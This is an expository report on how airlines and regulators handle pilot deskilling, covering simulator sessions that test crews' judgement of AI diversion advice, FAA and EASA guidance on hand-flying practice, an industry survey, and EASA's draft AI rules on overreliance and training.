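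The runway session therefore needs at least two other versions. In one, the repairs have finished, the tool's data are correct, and Airport A is the better choice. In the other, workers are due to reopen the full runway ten minutes before the crew would land, but the controller cannot yet confirm that it will open on time. The crew could go straight to Airport B, or head for A and set a fuel limit at which they will turn away. Either plan is reasonable, as long as a crew heading for A states its limit and keeps to it. Crews should not know which version they will get.

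Instructors also need to record how crews respond to correct advice. Suppose a crew receives seven correct recommendations and three wrong ones over a year of training. If it rejects all ten, it catches every error but shows no ability to tell good advice from bad. A crew that rejects two of the wrong ones and one of the correct ones misses an error but shows better judgement. Ten decisions are too few to grade a crew fairly, but an airline could combine the results of many crews to see whether its training improves their judgement or only makes them more suspicious of the AI.

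Training in critical thinking need not make people indecisive. In both Navy tests, the officers were no less confident in their preferred explanation after training, although none of them was judging advice from an AI. The greater risk of indecision may come from how often the simulated tool fails. A real tool might give bad advice once in hundreds of uses, and no airline can afford enough simulator time to reproduce that rate. Instructors should tell crews that the tool errs far more often in training than in service, and that doubts about a diversion tool are no reason to hesitate when a ground proximity warning sounds. No one yet knows how many wrong recommendations a course should include.

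## Practice without automated help, and the rules that call for it

Pilots can question an AI tool's answer more easily if they could have worked one out themselves. Simulator sessions exercise that ability, but most airline pilots have them only once or twice a year. Between sessions, pilots can practice by doing some of the computers' work themselves on ordinary flights. US and European regulators encourage airlines to let pilots practice hand-flying this way, mainly through non-binding guidance. Rules for AI are less advanced, and none in force sets how often pilots must work without an AI tool.

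### Which systems to switch off

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, lists five combinations of the flight director, autopilot and autothrottle for pilots to practise with, each of which leaves them with different tasks.

| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Off | Set the thrust and watch the speed |
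| On | Off | On | Move the controls to follow the steering commands |
| On | Off | Off | Follow the steering commands and set the thrust |
| Off | Off | On | Work out the pitch and bank from the instruments |
| Off | Off | Off | Work out the pitch, bank and thrust from the instruments |

With the flight director off, pilots have to read several instruments, judge how far the aircraft is from its path and decide on a correction. With the autothrottle off, they also have to adjust the thrust to control speed. Casner's 747 pilots had more trouble with speed than with staying on course, so practice without the autothrottle may be what many pilots need most.

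All of these combinations leave the flight management computer on, and its map still shows the route and the aircraft's position. A pilot can therefore fly a whole arrival accurately by hand without doing any navigation. Hand-flying also gives no practice in diagnosing failures if nothing fails. For both reasons, hand-flying alone cannot maintain cognitive flying skills, although it does seem to keep pilots' minds on the flight. The FAA points out that flying on raw data may also mean working without the map and the flight management computer. In accident and incident reports, the agency also sees a recurring link between pilots' hand-flying errors in abnormal situations and weak cognitive skills.

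A crew can practise navigation by hiding the map and flying from one radio beacon to the next, as the 747 pilots had to. Many modern arrival routes depend on the flight management computer, so crews often have to do this in the simulator. On an ordinary flight, they can leave the map on and check it against a beacon's bearing and distance.

Pilots can practise planning with every system on, as long as they work out an answer before looking at the computer's. For example, an airliner at 35,000 feet may have to cross a certain point at 5,000 feet. A common rule of thumb allows three miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so losing 30,000 feet takes about 90 miles, and slowing down takes perhaps another 10. The pilot therefore expects to start down about 100 miles before the point. If the computer shows 70 miles, the pilot has a reason to look for a mistake. Someone may have entered the crossing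 altitude as 15,000 feet, which would take only 60 miles of descent plus the 10 for slowing down. Wind also changes the answer, so a difference of a few miles is no cause for concern.

Crews with an AI tool that ranks diversion airports could practise during a quiet cruise by naming their own choice before checking the tool's ranking, and estimating the flying time and the fuel left on arrival. They could do this on most flights, since it doesn't require an emergency.

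Diagnosis is harder to practise on a real flight, because no crew should delay reading a genuine warning. In the simulator, an instructor can hide the alert message or the AI tool's diagnosis for a minute while the crew describe what the instruments show and suggest a cause. The instructor then reveals the system's answer, and the crew work out why it agrees or disagrees with theirs. The faults need to change between sessions, since the 747 pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings did no better on new ones. No study appears to have tested whether this kind of exercise preserves diagnostic skill.

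### Ordinary flights or the simulator

The simulator is the only safe place to practise many failures. It is also the main place to practise hand-flying at high altitude. The BEA found that the Air France 447 copilots lacked this practice. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, controllers usually separate aircraft by only 1,000 feet vertically, and crews normally have to let the autopilot hold the altitude. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a safety bulletin for airlines and national authorities, therefore lists altitude among the limits on hand-flying with passengers aboard.

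Ordinary flights expose pilots to real weather, changing traffic, fatigue and unplanned events, which simulators reproduce less well. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a talk at a 2025 training conference by Sunjoo Advani, who runs the consultancy International Development of Technology. He said that simulators teach basic skills but are very forgiving, and that pilots build confidence by flying the real aircraft. His point about confidence is plausible, but he presented no comparison of pilots who had practised in the two settings. Ordinary flights clearly allow more frequent practice, because a short-haul pilot may fly a dozen or more approaches a month.

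The FAA wants airlines to use both. It recommends that pilots hand-fly the whole departure and arrival at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. EASA is more cautious. In its bulletin, it notes the FAA's suggestion of extensive hand-flying in normal operations but says airlines should first assess carefully when pilots can practise with passengers aboard.

Workload is the strongest reason for that caution. A pilot flying by hand has less attention for everything else, so the other pilot must handle more of the radio calls and system settings while watching the flying closely. The crew can manage this easily on a clear morning at a quiet airport, but the autopilot frees both pilots to think when traffic is heavy, a storm is near the runway and the approach changes late. Both regulators tell airlines to weigh traffic, weather and the crew's experience, and the FAA adds fatigue,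 time of day, terrain and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA leaves the decision on each flight to the captain.

Weighing experience this way can keep practice from the pilots who need it most. A captain may reasonably let a seasoned first officer fly a difficult arrival by hand and tell a new one to leave the autopilot on. One respondent to the IDT survey commented that less experienced pilots practise less, and asked how they would ever gain the right experience. Airlines could have captains let new pilots practise early on in easy conditions, instead of waiting until they seem ready.

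Long-haul pilots also get fewer chances to land the plane. On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, but only one pilot flies the landing. The FAA therefore asks airlines to give these pilots regular opportunities to fly from one of the two control seats, as well as practice in the simulator.

Fuel is a smaller obstacle. A hand-flown approach usually follows the same route as an automatic one, though uneven use of thrust may burn a little more. A crew uses much more fuel if the approach goes badly and they have to climb away and start again, so a flight with little fuel to spare is a poor time to practise. Crews can practise estimating the descent point or choosing a diversion airport without using extra fuel.

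According to comments in the IDT survey, many pilots also avoid flying by hand because they fear that a small deviation will show up in flight-data monitoring and make them look bad. In this monitoring, an airline analyses recordings from its flights and flags those in which the aircraft went outside set limits, for example by flying too fast on the approach.

EASA recommends using the same monitoring to see how hand-flying affects precision, so that airlines can balance its benefits and drawbacks. That is sensible, because an airline should know if practice is making approaches less safe. But if pilots avoid practice because they fear the monitoring, the recordings will show very precise flying, most of it by the autopilot, and the airline will learn little about how its pilots would manage without the autopilot.

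Airlines could reduce the fear by treating small deviations on practice approaches as expected, while still following up anything dangerous. Confidentiality also matters. ECA and IFALPA say pilots consent to monitoring on the understanding that airlines will keep the data confidential and use them only for safety. The associations accept that AI could find patterns in flight data that people would miss, but they want experienced staff to interpret the causes. Otherwise, an AI system that picks out ever smaller deviations could give pilots another reason not to practise.

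### What airlines do in practice

In January 2016, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA had also not ensured that airlines' training paid enough attention to manual flying, and it lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitored the automation. The inspector general reviewed the FAA's oversight and did not measure pilots' skills.

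In 2017, the FAA issued a safety alert recommending that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe, according to *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025). In its 2022 guidance, the FAA warned that requiring automation too often may make it harder for pilots to retain manual skills. It also said that many hand-flown exercises, such as an approach on one engine, are so familiar and repetitive that they may not reveal a pilot's real ability. It suggested instead a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, the autothrottle or a controller's guidance, which requires the pilot to plan the descent as well as fly it.

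The FAA and EASA both state that their advice is not binding, so European airlines' policies vary widely. EASA found that some airlines require pilots to use full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage them to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

Advani presented the most recent figures on airlines worldwide in a talk he prepared with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. IDT had surveyed heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines, although Halldale's summary of the talk gives the number as 22.

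| What the survey asked about | All airlines | European airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Limited knowledge of their own pilots' manual flying proficiency | 30% | 0% |
| Train manual flying only in the simulator | 17% | 0% |
| Give manual flying specific attention in simulator training | 90% | 100% |

Most respondents favoured practice on ordinary flights, and many wanted more of it, but they disagreed about whether to make any of it mandatory.

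The sample was so small that 30% is about seven airlines and 17% about four. The respondents were describing programmes they ran themselves, so they may have made them sound better than they are. Advani questioned some of the European answers because the safety department, rather than the training department, often monitored pilots' proficiency. The European figures also need to be read with care because EASA found that some airlines forbid hand-flying outside take-off and landing. Such an airline could have been missing from the sample, or could count an ordinary landing as practice. Most importantly, the survey asked about policies and opinions, so it did not measure how many hours pilots fly by hand or how well they do it.

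Advani also described data, separate from the survey, from one airline outside Europe. After disconnecting the autopilot on the approach, 25% to 30% of its pilots began to use a significant amount of rudder, although their landings were not necessarily bad. In another case, a senior instructor struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, a backup mode with much less help from the flight computers. These observations suggest that weaknesses in manual flying can go unnoticed in ordinary operations, but one airline and a few instructors are too small a sample to show how common such weaknesses are.

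The survey covered conventional automation and manual flying. Airlines have no comparable figures on how often their pilots navigate, plan or diagnose problems without a computer giving them the answer, even though these skills seem to fade faster than manual flying skills.

### Europe's proposed rules for AI

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires risk management and human oversight, among other things, for high-risk AI systems. For aircraft, these requirements mostly take effect through aviation law, so EASA has to write rules that reflect them. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should maintain aviation's current level of safety.

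The proposal was still a draft in September 2026. Comments had closed in March, and Ryan reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses. The law behind the proposal was also under revision. The European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that in March 2026 members voted on amendments to a legislative proposal that would alter both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation, and sent it back for negotiation.

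NPA 2025-07 sets out general requirements for any AI system in aviation. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for each part of the industry. EASA's plan for the work lists aircrew and training organisations among those affected, so any specific duty to train pilots seems more likely to come in the second proposal.

EASA's concept papers give a better idea of what it may ask for, though they are not law either. EASA describes the 2024 paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. In it, EASA tells developers to ensure that an AI system "bears no risk of creating overreliance". EASA says that reliance becomes overreliance when users can no longer oversee the system, and that developers should test whether users can still oversee it.

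"No risk" is an impossible standard if taken literally, because even the diversion tool that did no more than mark up to three airports led most of its users to overlook the traffic at Hanover. The definition is more useful because it turns a vague worry about trust into a question that researchers can test. But a pilot's ability to oversee a tool can change. Pilots who have compared airports unaided for 15 years might pass a test before the tool enters service and fail the same test after using the tool for five years, and a developer who tested them only before it entered service would miss the decline.

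The 2024 paper also calls for developers to collect data in service and check that their design assumptions still hold. Its examples concern the AI, such as whether it is operating in conditions unlike those in its training data. If a safety case assumes that pilots will catch the tool's errors, developers and airlines could also check that assumption by testing pilots without the tool every year or two.

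Under an objective specific to deskilling, the developer should assess the risk that users will lose skills, and reduce it by analysing their training needs and providing the training. A separate objective covers the new skills people need to use the system. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation for the agency, Waller labels the two "Risk of de-skilling" and "Competency gap", and shows them with a provision for organisations to "adapt the training to AI".

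Regulators need to treat these two objectives separately, because training for one can leave the other unmet. A course on how to use a diversion tool would close a competency gap, but pilots could complete it without choosing an airport unaided. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the AI Act required staff to have enough "AI literacy". But someone who understands how a tool works may still be unable to do the task without it.

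The deskilling objective also falls mainly on the developer, while the airline decides how its pilots train and fly. A developer can recommend that crews make one decision in ten without its tool, but it cannot make an airline schedule this practice. For the objective to change what pilots do, EASA would have to place a matching duty on airlines.

EASA invited comments until 12 August 2026 on the draft third issue of the concept paper, which also extends the guidance to more kinds of AI. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Deskilling could matter even more in the remotely supervised operations the draft covers, because a supervisor who steps in only after an alert would get very little practice. But these systems are some way off. Mitchell said EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, so the first rules will mostly affect tools that leave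 the pilot with full authority.

EASA's 2026 conference paper shows how much may depend on people's unaided skill. EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also says that AI tools approved aviation organisations use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. That is reasonable as long as people can do the verification. If they lose the skill, the organisation will be relying on a tool that has not been formally qualified and whose output its staff cannot check.

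### The American approach

The FAA has not proposed equivalent AI specifications. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours working within existing aviation requirements and introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. The FAA was part of the group that worked on EASA's proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026).

EASA has made addressing deskilling an explicit objective for AI but says relatively little about how pilots should practise. The FAA gives much more detailed advice on practice, but for conventional automation. Parts of that advice would also work well for AI. For example, the FAA tells airlines to keep responsibility for the flight path with the pilots and to prepare crews for malfunctions that have no specific procedure. An airline could apply both points to an AI tool without waiting for a new rule.

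### What the industry thinks

In an EASA survey conducted in 2024 and 2025, 231 aviation professionals rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI, such as supporting pilots when they break off a landing, monitoring people's bodies for signs of fatigue or stress, and assigning crews to flights. Berlenga (2025) reports in *Ethics for AI in Aviation* that the case about deskilling scored lowest, at 3.62 out of 7. Acceptance averaged 4.4 across all eight, according to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*.

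In the deskilling case, respondents imagined that they were air traffic controllers in 2035. Most were therefore judging a job they had never done, with technology that does not yet exist. Their answers show that the prospect of losing skills bothers people in aviation, but they are not evidence of whether AI reduces skill. The score is only slightly below the middle of the scale, which suggests unease more than rejection.

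Two-thirds of the respondents rejected at least one of the eight cases, but this doesn't necessarily show broad opposition, because the group could include people who accepted the other seven. If everyone had a 13% chance of rejecting each case, independently of the others, about two-thirds would reject at least one. People who reject one use of AI probably tend to reject others too, so the real rate for each case was likely higher, but it can't be estimated well from the two-thirds figure alone. The respondents agreed much more clearly about regulation, which they strongly supported in all eight cases.

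Two pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, have more specific views on training. They want it to cover critical thinking, decisions under stress and the use of intuition, and to keep pilots developing their creative and intuitive skills despite high levels of automation. They also want pilots to trust each AI system only as far as its abilities justify, and to challenge its output when necessary. These aims fit the research on AI advice fairly well, except for intuition, which is unreliable in situations unlike any the pilot has met. The associations do not say how airlines should teach these skills or how often pilots should practise them.

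The US pilots' union ALPA concentrates on manual flying. Ewing reports in *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills* that ALPA's first vice president, the Boeing 787 captain Wendy Morse, wants pilots to "go back to our roots" and keep flying by hand throughout their careers. ALPA is also campaigning against single-pilot airliners, so it has an interest in stressing what human pilots contribute, but its advice on hand-flying agrees with that of both regulators.

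Instructors may lose skills too. Heads of training at an industry meeting feared that people who relied too much on AI to assess trainees would lose the ability to think critically on their own, which Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* calls "cognitive erosion". They wanted AI to support instructors without replacing them, and to explain why it had marked an answer wrong. Their concern was about training, but it also matters for the cockpit, because an instructor who depends on an AI's grades would find it hard to notice that a crew no longer reasons for itself.

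### Does any rule set an amount of practice?

Airline pilots in the United States and Europe must generally have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But they can meet this rule while the autopilot flies almost everything in between, and it doesn't require them to navigate, plan or diagnose problems without the computers.

US rules also require airlines to train pilots in certain hand-flown manoeuvres, including recovering from a stall, flying with unreliable airspeed readings, and flying an instrument approach after an engine failure. These rules ensure that pilots perform the manoeuvres from time to time in the simulator, but they do not require a set amount of hand-flying on ordinary flights. Leonidov found no requirement for regular manual practice more often than the annual checks.

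The FAA advises airlines against setting their own quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, "unless based on validated scientific evidence". A pilot two hours short at the end of the month might fly by hand in unsuitable weather, and another might meet the quota on easy stretches that exercise little skill. Advani has said that making practice mandatory does not always lead to a better solution. But when no minimum is required, an airline can forbid practice on ordinary flights without breaking any rule.

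Leonidov tried to calculate how often pilots need to practise. His model assumes that skill fades along a curve:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the skill at the start, R(t) is what remains after time t without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. He sets 80% of the starting level as the minimum acceptable skill, and assumes that the cognitive skills involved in manual flight decline by about 30% in four months. With these figures, λ is about 0.089 per month, and a pilot would reach the minimum after about two and a half months.

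The answer depends heavily on the 30% figure, which has weak support. Leonidov attributes it to Casner and colleagues, but they tested each pilot only once, so they could not have measured a decline over four months. If the true loss were 15%, the same formula would allow about five and a half months between sessions. The 80% minimum is a convention, and nobody has shown that a pilot at 79% is unsafe.

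Better evidence supports frequent practice in general. Ebbatson and Haslbeck both found that pilots' recent flying predicted their manual performance better than their total experience did. But neither established how much practice is enough, and their results concern manual control. No one knows even roughly how much practice is enough for cognitive skills or for skills that an AI tool takes over.

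An airline could compare practice records with simulator test results to find out whether practice without automated help improves pilots' performance. It would have to keep the records confidential and out of pilots' grades, or pilots might report practice they had not done. Even if pilots who practised more clearly did better, this would not prove that practice was the cause, since keen pilots may both practise more and fly better. To check, the airline could randomly assign pilots different amounts of practice and test everyone again after a year.
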